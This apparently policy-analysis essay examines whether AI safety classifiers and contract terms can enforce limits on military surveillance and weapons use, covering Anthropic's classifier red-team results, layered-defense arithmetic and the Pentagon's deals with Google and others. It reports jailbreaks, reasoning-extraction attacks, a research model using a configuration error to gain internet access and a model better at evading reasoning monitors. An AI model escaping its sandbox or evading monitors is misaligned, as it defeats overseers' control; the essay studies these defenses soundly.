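Claude's refusals and Anthropic's classifiers can't tell the two searches in Ohio apart either, which helps explain why Amodei fought over contract language. A contract binds the officer and his lawyers, who know where the tables came from, while a filter doesn't have that information. But Anthropic would need the same information to detect a breach of the contract.

The 0.05 is only an illustration. Nobody has published the distance for any use on a classified network, and it must vary from nearly 1 for some weapons requests to nearly 0 for the searches in Ohio. So the inequality doesn't confirm Amodei's 80%, but it does turn the dispute into a factual question about how different forbidden uses look from permitted ones in the data the filter receives.

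### A million requests a day

Even a filter with plenty of clues can produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. (A million is plausible for GenAI.mil, which has 1.7 million users, though classified networks probably carry less.) A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate flags 90 of the 100 forbidden requests. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 permitted ones, which is about 1,000. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are correct, or one in 12.

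The filters with a distance of 0.05 do far worse on the same traffic.

| Filter, at a 0.1% false alarm rate | Forbidden requests flagged per day | Permitted requests flagged per day | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection | 90 | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 5.1% detection (concentrated clues) | About 5 | About 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.11% detection (one weak clue) | One every nine days | About 1,000 | 1 in 9,000 |

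If the first filter blocks whatever it flags, about 1,000 lawful requests fail every day, and the customer has a good reason to ask for a looser threshold. If people instead review each flag for five minutes, they need about 91 hours a day, or 11 to 12 full-time reviewers. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% without reducing detection.

The filter is still useful because it has turned a search for one request in 10,000 into a search for one in 12. Doctors screen for rare diseases similarly, with a cheap test for everyone and a better one for those who test positive. The second test works because it adds new information. For the searches in Ohio, that information would be a purchase record or a consent form, and the Army has both.

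### Where the missing information could come from

The bound depends on what the filter receives, so the obvious remedy is to give it more information. Palantir may have been better placed to do this than either developer. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Mathews. A developer's classifier may get only the text that passes through the model, while the surrounding platform can also hold the tables, the user accounts and the program that acts on the answer. A classifier built into that platform could use facts that never reach the model, so Amodei's list of things a model doesn't know would be a weaker objection to it. It is not publicly known whether the classifier Palantir offered would have worked this way.

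Karp is "totally in favor" of limits for domestic agencies, and Palantir has long had a privacy and civil liberties team. But Palantir also supplies the Pentagon, and Karp says the department should have "wide license" to use these products. A developer that relied on Palantir's filter to restrain the Pentagon would therefore be relying on a contractor whose chief executive thinks the department needs little restraint.

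**Whole accounts and workflows.** Weak clues can add up. If the filter again looks for the word "residence" but judges an account on 1,000 requests instead of one, it will find the word about 500 times in an account in permitted use and about 550 times in one in forbidden use, with both counts typically varying by 16 either way. At the same false alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter now catches about half of the forbidden accounts, compared with 0.11% of forbidden requests when it judged each request alone.

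That is a large improvement, but it assumes that everything the account does is forbidden and that the requests vary independently. If an officer hides one forbidden search among 999 ordinary ones, the combined requests provide almost no evidence of it. If permitted and forbidden requests look identical, a thousand provide no more evidence than one. The customer also controls who gets an account. If an integrator sends every user's requests through one shared connection, the developer can't tell which requests came from the same user unless the integrator passes on that information.

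A long-running surveillance program gives a filter many chances to detect it. If each request independently had a 5.1% chance of being flagged, the filter would flag at least one of 100 requests 99.5% of the time. But if the program reuses one template, the filter will probably flag either all of its requests or none. The operators can also rewrite the template until it passes.

Metadata is information about a request other than its content, such as the office it came from, the size of the attached table and the time until the next request. It could help show whether a person reviews the answers, which is the hardest fact to find in the text. If a system acts on each answer within half a second, no officer has read it. But the record of when the system acted belongs to the customer, and an officer who approves everything without reading may leave the same timings as one who reads quickly.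 In Ohio, the name of the office wouldn't help, because the same security office runs both searches.

A provenance label on each table could state where the data came from, whose data they are and under what authority the agency holds them. If the labels are truthful, the two searches in Ohio look completely different, and the distance between them rises from 0 to 1. If only some labels are truthful, the distance is the share of forbidden uses that carry a truthful label. If officers label 60% of the forbidden tables correctly and pass the rest off as Army data, the filter can catch at most about 60% of forbidden uses.

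Cryptographic signatures can prove who wrote a label and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the label was true. A data broker could sign its tables when it sells them, so that the label wouldn't depend on the Pentagon's honesty. An officer could still copy the rows into a new table without the label. To prevent this, the filter would have to refuse all unlabeled data, and the Pentagon would have to accept losing the large amount of ordinary material that nobody has labeled.

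Labels would probably do the most good where the customer wants to obey the rules. They would stop an officer who didn't realize that his table came from a broker. They would also make deliberate misuse more awkward, since somebody would have to enter a false statement in a record that an inspector might read later. Amodei's 20% may undervalue this protection, which depends more on how many people are willing to lie for a program than on whether a machine can be fooled.

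A reviewer with a security clearance can ask the officer whose phones are involved, which a classifier usually can't do. But unless she is allowed to ask and to check the answer against a purchase record, she has only the text the filter reads and faces the same limit. She also has to decide what counts as a violation. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that "illegal surveillance of Americans" seems simple but occupies "whole armies" of lawyers. Classifiers have the same problem, because someone has to sort their training examples into permitted and forbidden.

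The developers also want to limit their own role. In his statement of March 5, Amodei wrote that no private company should be involved in operational decision-making, and that Anthropic's two exceptions concern only "high-level usage areas". But checking whether an officer reviews a target before a strike requires looking at the particular operation, even if the person checking takes no part in the decision.

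A disputed episode from early 2026 suggests how the Pentagon might receive such questions. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reported that officials monitoring the seizure of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, had Claude on their screens through Palantir's platform. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said that an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Anthropic did not learn about the operation from its own monitoring in either version. In the official's version, Anthropic only asked a question, and the Pentagon held that against it.

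## Anthropic's and OpenAI's published tests of safety layers

Anthropic has published two rounds of tests of filters for material that is dangerous in itself, such as weapon recipes. These tests are probably the strongest public evidence that a safety layer can do more than reassure people. Anthropic ran both rounds itself, but it paid outsiders to attack the filters and reported where they got through.

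### How Constitutional Classifiers work

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to answer questions that its safeguards should block. They worried most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A novice who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers at many steps and can't tell when one is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally helps far less than a reliable one.

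The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules for what content to block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and what to allow, such as high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers for each rule. The researchers translate and reword these samples, add simulated attacks and harmless text, and train two classifiers on the result.

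The first classifier checks the user's request, and the second checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, the developer can rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

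To measure how much each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half of the forbidden detail that an unprotected model typically gives.

| Protection in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Trained refusals only | About 14% |
| Refusals and the request classifier | 2% |
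| Refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model "failed" most of the time, probably because testers had watered down their questions to get past the classifiers. The gap between the second and last rows is still large. On these prompts, most of the protection came from the classifiers and very little from trained refusals.

### The 2025 results came from two different systems

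For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug-bounty program, and about 183 actively participated. It offered them up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they learned which of their answers had passed and could revise failed attempts. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the program, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

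None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Nine contained such answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the surrounding software kept sending text for up to 128 more tokens. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this mistake.

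The system that withstood this testing also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a more practical version, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only trained refusals, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

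People spent thousands of hours attacking one version of the system, but the low refusal rate came from a different version. A reader who saw only the abstract could easily think both results came from the same system.

### The 2026 successor

A later build of the same two-classifier design did not repeat the earlier success. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), testers attacked it with eight questions. They found 13 "high-risk" flaws, meaning methods that got more than five of the eight answered in at least half the detail. Four of these worked on all eight questions, and finding one took 27 hours on average.

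Anthropic's main fix was to have one classifier judge each answer together with the request that prompted it. This was safer but took 50% more computation to run, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce it. In the final system, a linear probe checks every conversation by applying a simple formula to numbers the main model has already computed while writing, which takes very little extra computation. If the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also examines the conversation and the system combines the two scores.

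The probe needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that only sends requests to someone else's model, as an integrator might, couldn't add one without help from whoever runs it.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Attack attempts | Added computing cost, older design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-classifier design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
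| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in running costs. If the older design added roughly the 23.7% measured in 2025, the final system adds less than 1%, so developers can no longer plausibly say that filters of this kind are too expensive to run.

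The improvement in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare a refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real traffic, with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own table puts the older design at 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The evidence on security is also thinner than the table suggests, because the counts are so small. If the final system were exactly as weak as the one before it, testers would find about 1.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts on average, and by luck alone they would find one or none about half the time. If it were as weak as the oldest design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. (Both figures assume that attempts are independent, and testers also faced different questions and payments in some rounds.)

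The more important result is that in an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions, but that result applies only to the people in the program. The paid testers had found no such method against the previous version either, and Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program then did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

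### What the UK institute found

The British government's AI Security Institute has less reason than Anthropic to want good results. It tests safeguards from several developers and works with the developers to fix them. In December 2025, it said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

The effort required had increased, though. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the second of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. The report also says that safeguards are much better for some models and some kinds of request than for others. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection varies across companies, so good results for Anthropic's classifiers are weak evidence about OpenAI's.

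The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard may not stay a reliable measure of its strength. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, breaking a safeguard that once took weeks of skilled work may take much less, at least until developers respond.

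A safeguard that takes 40 times as much work to beat reduces risk even if specialists can still get past it, so these classifiers are not safety theater. They would become theater if the developer told customers that nobody could get past them.

### OpenAI's tests and its November account

OpenAI also tests its public models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report for a model released in September, has sections on jailbreaks within one message and over several turns. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* deals with attackers who extract a model's hidden reasoning to train a copy without its safeguards. In an internal test, automated attacks recovered that reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time from its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated safeguards. Because the model changed along with its safeguards, the safeguards may not account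 for the whole drop.

The same release got worse in another respect. The system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance." In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A good result for one version may not hold for the next, and a customer with a multi-year contract will probably use several versions.

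OpenAI's fullest description of its safeguards is the post it published on November 18, 2026. OpenAI organizes them in four layers, so that when one fails another can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. It relies mostly on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while it trains a model. Once outsiders use the model, its trained behavior and the controls in the surrounding system matter more. A model needs to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

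The post gives evidence that monitoring can catch a real problem. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitors noticed a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output also stops if the control system itself goes down, as it should.

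These controls mostly protect against a model that misbehaves. OpenAI owns the servers, writes the alerts and wants the model to stay within its limits, so nobody with authority over the system is working against the monitors. The red lines in the Pentagon agreement instead address misuse by the customer.

The November post also makes less confident claims than OpenAI's February post about the Pentagon deal. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its sandboxes were impossible to breach.

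### The arithmetic of layered defenses

OpenAI was describing its approach to safety as layered before it had a deal for classified networks. According to *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a December 2025 brief for Bloomberg, the company's strategy for increasingly capable models is to "mitigate risk through layered safety stack." Layers are appealing because several together can miss far fewer forbidden uses than any one alone. If a system has three layers that each miss 10% of forbidden uses, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of them, or one in a thousand.

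Now suppose that 5% of forbidden uses look ordinary to every layer, so all three miss them. All three still miss 0.1% of the other 95%, so the total is 5% + 0.095%, or about 5.1%. That is roughly 50 times as many misses as before, although each layer catches the other cases as often as it did.

In general, if a share *s* of forbidden uses is invisible to all layers, and each of *k* layers independently misses a share *m* of the rest, then the system misses

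*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*<sup>*k*</sup>

Extra layers shrink the second term and leave the first one alone.

| Number of layers | Missed, if every case is visible to every layer | Missed, if 5% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

Adding a fourth layer of the same kind improves the last column by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Giving just one of the three layers enough information to recognize half of the invisible cases would bring the total below 3%. A buyer should therefore ask what information each layer has that the others lack, because the number of layers is a poor guide to that.

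Anthropic's results suggest that real layers overlap. In the 2025 test, the request classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that had beaten the trained refusals, and the answer classifier let through one in four of those that remained. The answer classifier may have stopped a smaller share because the layers overlap, or because it is the weaker classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues measured overlap more directly and found that two classifiers made from similar language models tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe's mistakes differed more. Pairing the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, even though it used less computing power. So adding a different kind of layer can help more than duplicating a good one.

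But the probe and the classifiers still work from the same conversation. If nothing in it distinguishes a permitted search from a forbidden one, as with the two searches of phone locations in Ohio, building the layers differently won't help. For surveillance, the invisible share could be much higher than 5%. If it were 60%, three layers that each missed only 10% of the visible cases would let through just over 60% of all cases.

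### Why the results don't carry over to government use

Some of the protection would carry over. If someone on GenAI.mil asked for help with a biological weapon, a classifier like Anthropic's should work about as well there as on a public service, and the Pentagon would presumably want it to work.

The red lines are harder to enforce with a classifier. Suppose Anthropic wrote a constitution against domestic surveillance, with one rule that forbids tracing phones from a data broker's records and another that permits tracing phones whose owners have agreed to it. The model that writes the training examples could produce nearly identical conversations for both rules, with opposite labels. A classifier trained on them would either guess or block both kinds of conversation.

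Grading would run into the same problem. Anthropic's graders compared each answer with a checklist of technical facts and counted it as harmful if it matched enough of them. There is no such checklist for a list of phones and home addresses, because whether the list is harmful depends on where the records came from. Nor is there one for ranking the vehicles in a drone photograph by military value, which is ordinary work on a military network.

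A partial leak also matters more in surveillance than in weapons development. The test was built around universal jailbreaks because a weapon-maker needs many answers. In a simplified model of a weapons project, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. He would get detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step project only about 0.6% of the time. An officer who wants to know who attended a protest may need only one answer, and at the same rate he would get it 60% of the time.

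The false alarm rate also depends on who is asking. Anthropic set its thresholds using public chat traffic, where few people ask about toxic chemicals. In the 2025 study, wrongful refusals rose more sharply on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Staff at an Army laboratory working on protection against nerve agents would routinely ask such questions, so they would either get many more refusals or want a looser threshold.

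Anthropic invited hundreds of outsiders to try to break its system, told them how the defenses worked and paid them $95,000 in total. The UK institute has tested systems from several companies. On a classified network, both kinds of tester would need clearances and the customer's permission, and the developer might not be free to publish what they found. Without such tests, a fault like the 128 extra tokens could go unnoticed for a long time.

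The largest difference may be what the customer wants. Nearly all of Anthropic's customers would be glad to have nerve-agent questions blocked, so the testers represented a small number of outsiders. But a red line is supposed to stop the customer itself, which doesn't need a jailbreak if it can get the settings changed by contract.

### One model, several settings

Developers already sell different levels of protection to different buyers, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column from July 2026, describes them as two deployments, with more safety guardrails on Fable 5 and fewer abilities switched off in Mythos 5. The US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 after negotiations with Anthropic, while Mythos 5 remained available only to specific partners.

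Those partners have to agree to far stricter terms of use. Anthropic relaxed some technical limits for customers it had vetted and relied more on these terms. This can make sense because a security team may need the help that a public filter blocks. But somebody who tested Fable 5 and found strong filters would learn little about what a Mythos 5 customer can do.

OpenAI draws similar distinctions for work on computer security. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned about how good the model was at breaking into systems (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Astra refuses some security requests, but approved customers can get more help through a program called Daybreak. Its Daybreak Blue tier is for defenders, and its Daybreak Red tier is for people who have permission to attack systems to find weaknesses.

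In November, Daybreak Red customers were the first to get GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. It is a separate model rather than Astra with weaker filters. Still, two customers who both "use GPT-6" may face very different limits. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from some researchers that the Blue tier's limits put defenders at a disadvantage.

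OpenAI paired the wider access with closer supervision. Daybreak customers who use GPT-6 Cyber face additional identity checks, high-risk requests trigger more frequent check-ins with OpenAI, and OpenAI has added monitoring for rule-breaking. This is a reasonable exchange for a commercial security firm because OpenAI can see enough to withdraw access from someone who abuses it. OpenAI would have trouble offering the same exchange if the Pentagon asked for looser filters on a classified network, since it would need the Pentagon's cooperation to monitor use.

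## Google's agreement and the power to change the settings

The Pentagon seems to have secured Google's agreement to loosen its AI filters on request, so it wouldn't need to trick them. On April 28, 2026, The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that Google had agreed to supply its AI models for classified work. Reuters summarized the report in a story carried by CGTN.

According to that summary, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The two sides agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

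### What Google has confirmed

Reuters could not verify the report, according to the copy of its story published by radio station 97.9 WEVE. A second unnamed source has since confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*), and on May 1 the Pentagon announced an agreement with Google for its classified networks. So the deal exists, and the broad permission is fairly well established.

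The duty to change the filters is less certain. Google told Reuters that it provides "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", meaning the customer's software sends requests to a model and gets answers. It also said that it opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Neither statement confirms or denies the duty.

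In October, Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for "reviewing and entering" government contracts, including compliance with its acceptable use policies, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google was describing a check it makes before signing a contract, but a request to loosen a filter would come afterwards.

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, publicly condemned the deal and listed the same terms, including a commitment to "modify safety filters at government request". He had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. He may have learned the terms inside the company or from the press. Google probably did make this commitment, but nobody has published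 the clause.

### "Should not" and "shall not"

In a contract, "should" usually expresses advice and "shall" creates a duty. Suppose the Pentagon used Gemini to compile files on a city's protesters from data it had lawfully bought. Google could complain that the two sides had agreed the system should not be used this way. To enforce the limit, Google would have to show that the Pentagon had promised not to do this, and experts cited by Nolan say the wording imposes no enforceable obligation. Google would also need a way to find out about the files and a remedy once it did.

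A statement of intent can still have some effect, but this depends on people who already want to respect it. A cautious Pentagon lawyer could cite it against a questionable project, and a judge might consult it if another term were ambiguous.

The sentence is also ambiguous, because "without appropriate human oversight and control" may apply only to autonomous weapons or to mass surveillance as well. On the second reading, the two sides don't object to mass surveillance of Americans if it has appropriate human oversight and control. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity, which one comma could have removed.

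Google's wording uses a weaker verb than OpenAI's, but it covers more in one respect because it mentions target selection. OpenAI's published clause concerns a system that would "independently direct" a weapon. A program that picks vehicles for a separate system to strike therefore falls more clearly under Google's wording.

### Who can change the filter

If Google's filter blocked an Army office from matching phones near a protest with home addresses, and the office believed the search was lawful, its command could ask Google to loosen the filter. Google would have to help under the reported terms, while OpenAI says it could refuse such a request.

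| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful purposes" |
| Safety settings | Google helps change them at the government's request | OpenAI claims "full discretion" |
| Domestic surveillance | "Should not be used for" | "Shall not be intentionally used for", in wording agreed in March |
| Basis for these terms | Unnamed sources | Published excerpts and OpenAI's description |

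Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to offer some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, and that Google's offers none. He reads Google's terms as requiring the company to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He also warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may undermine its assurances. The available evidence therefore favors OpenAI, though it includes OpenAI's own favorable description of its contract.

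Google's filter can help the Pentagon discipline its staff, but it can do little to restrain the Pentagon itself, which can have the settings changed. A clerk who wants to look up a former girlfriend can't call Google and have the settings altered, and her commanders would probably be glad that the filter stopped her. Suppose the filter catches 90% of forbidden requests while it is on, and clerks like her get it switched off 5% of the time. It then stops 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of their forbidden requests. If the Pentagon's leadership wants a program and gets the filter switched off 95% of the time, the same filter stops 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, of the program's forbidden requests.

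This also limits what a test can show. An outside laboratory could find in June that the filter works well, and the government could ask for a different threshold in July. To rely on the June result, the public would have to know whether anyone had requested a change since then.

The reported phrase "safety settings and filters" may not, however, cover the refusals trained into the model, which normally take retraining to change. If Google only has to loosen the settings and filters, Gemini might still refuse some requests afterward. That protection could also be lost if Google has to supply a more compliant version of the model.

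### Eight suppliers and the most permissive one

The Pentagon's May 1 announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists Google and seven other companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense reports that the first list had seven names and that the Pentagon added Oracle later the same day. The announcement describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and mentions neither surveillance nor autonomous weapons.

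Several of the companies have said their technology will not be used for those purposes, according to TechSpot. The Pentagon replied that such uses would be illegal and asked the companies to trust its oversight. That answer does not cover location records the government buys, which it can lawfully analyze with AI. In July, the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office criticized the department for not telling Congress and the public how it uses the tools.

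Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide data centers as well as AI, so one company's model may run on another's machines. The developer's promise about its filters then depends partly on a second company, whose contract is also secret.

Having more suppliers also gives users more chances to get a forbidden request answered, because the request has to get past only one of the models, whereas it would have to get past every layer around a single model. If four models each independently blocked 90% of forbidden requests, all four would block only 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%, of them, so a user who tried each model in turn would succeed 34% of the time instead of 10%. Real models probably refuse many of the same requests, which would make the increase smaller. But if one of the four ran without filters or refusals, restrictions on the other three would hardly matter for any task that the unrestricted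 model could do.

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. This is an ordinary reason to want several suppliers, since a military that relied on one company for AI would suffer if that company failed, raised its prices or changed its mind.

### When the customer runs the model

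Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, which customers can inspect and modify. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, planned to release similar models but had not released any when the Pentagon announced the deal. Both companies take an open-weight approach, in which the developer publishes a model's weights and anyone with suitable computers can run it.

Once the Pentagon copies the weights onto its own servers, most of the developer's safety layer does not come with them. The Pentagon decides who gets an account, writes the system instructions and keeps the logs. It may install a classifier that the developer recommends and set the threshold wherever it likes, or leave the classifier out. The developer sees no requests and cannot push an update or withdraw the model.

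Trained refusals are part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with further training, for example on military requests paired with helpful answers. This is technically possible without the developer's help or permission, although a license could forbid it. The protection of cloud-only deployment is also lost, because someone with the weights could copy a small enough model onto a drone.

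Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source," according to TechSpot. For a buyer this is plausible. With an open model, the Pentagon's own engineers can look for hidden flaws, run tests without asking anyone and add monitoring that reads the model's internal calculations. They can also keep using the model if the supplier leaves. These advantages protect the customer but don't stop it from crossing a red line.

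Public documents don't show how the Pentagon runs Nemotron, and Nvidia's staff may well operate it under unpublished terms. But in the simplest case, where the government runs the model itself, an open-weight supplier has even less control than Google. The government has to ask Google to change a filter, so at least a few Google employees learn that someone wanted it changed.

### The civilian contract terms

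The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the civilian government, tried to write a similar power into its standard contract in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden conflicting terms in the supplier's agreements.

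The draft severely limited suppliers' restrictions. A company with a usage policy against domestic surveillance could not have relied on that policy, and would presumably have had to switch off any filter that enforced it. But GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a company that had trained a restriction into its model could have argued that it had nothing to switch off. That would have rewarded suppliers for putting their restrictions where they are hardest to change, which GSA can't have wanted.

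The draft appeared about a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses it in that context. The draft quickly drew objections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" and singled out the irrevocable license. Industry also objected, but for different reasons, including a ban on foreign components.

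GSA gave way in its June 17 revision, which dropped both the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The government's license now covered only the purposes defined in each contract or order, and only commercially available features. GSA issued the final clause on September 28 and put it into effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking still to follow. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the versions and does not mention the ban on refusals returning.

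The final clause still overrides conflicting commercial agreements. The law-firm alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists contractor policies and terms of service among the documents the clause overrides. A usage policy against surveillance might still apply, because the clause no longer requires contractors to allow every lawful use. But an agency could define an order's purpose so broadly that the policy conflicts with the order, which would renew the dispute in a contract that few people read.

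Suppliers must also tell the government within seven days about certain changes that weaken safety guardrails, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). This protects an agency from a supplier that quietly loosens its model, but it doesn't protect the public if the agency asked for the change. The March draft also required "eyes off" handling, which kept suppliers' staff from reading government data unless strictly necessary, and the June version still limits human access. These privacy rules are sensible, but they weaken suppliers' monitoring and may make misuse harder to find.

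Civil-liberties groups mostly welcomed the outcome. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the pared-back text leaves "less opportunity for political weaponization" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*), but he still thinks an official could use it to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of EFF worries about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she finds unclear.

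GSA dropped the power to override refusals after publishing its draft and taking comments. The Pentagon negotiated with Google in secret and, if the reports are right, got a similar power.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon wants to preserve "all flexibility in defense" and not be limited by AI developers' warnings, according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. There is a serious democratic argument for this. Voters can replace the president and Congress but not Google's chief executive. Courts can strike down an unlawful program, and Congress can forbid one that is currently legal. If suppliers set the limits instead, a few executives would make national policy through product settings, and could change it whenever their investors or employees objected. With eight suppliers, the military might also have to follow a different set of rules for each one.

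Filters can also block legitimate requests in an emergency. Suppose a headquarters under missile attack sends 1,000 legitimate requests through a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The chance that the filter blocks at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. The true figure could be higher, because emergencies produce unusual requests and the developer will have tuned the filter on ordinary ones. An officer who has to call a company in California for an exception may lose time she needs to respond to the attack.

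Some of Google's critics have practical objections to the deal. More than 600 employees urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject it, arguing that this was the only way to prevent misuse. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seems to have "limited visibility" into how the military deploys its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that he also considers current models "not robust enough" for such work. The employees who resigned over the deal showed conviction, but their resignations don't prove that anyone has misused Gemini.

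Kirsch's second complaint illustrates a difference between political and technical questions that the Pentagon overlooks in its argument. Google has no special authority on political questions, such as whether the government should track its citizens. But the people who built a model probably know more than Congress about its errors, including whether it can reliably tell a missile launcher from a milk truck. A supplier that refuses to let an unreliable product choose targets is therefore making a technical judgment more than a political one.

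On surveillance, the democratic argument depends on Congress passing laws. Axios reported in April that lawmakers were far from passing limits on military AI. Without new limits, "any lawful purpose" means whatever older laws don't forbid. Secrecy weakens the argument further, since voters and courts can hardly correct a program they don't know about.

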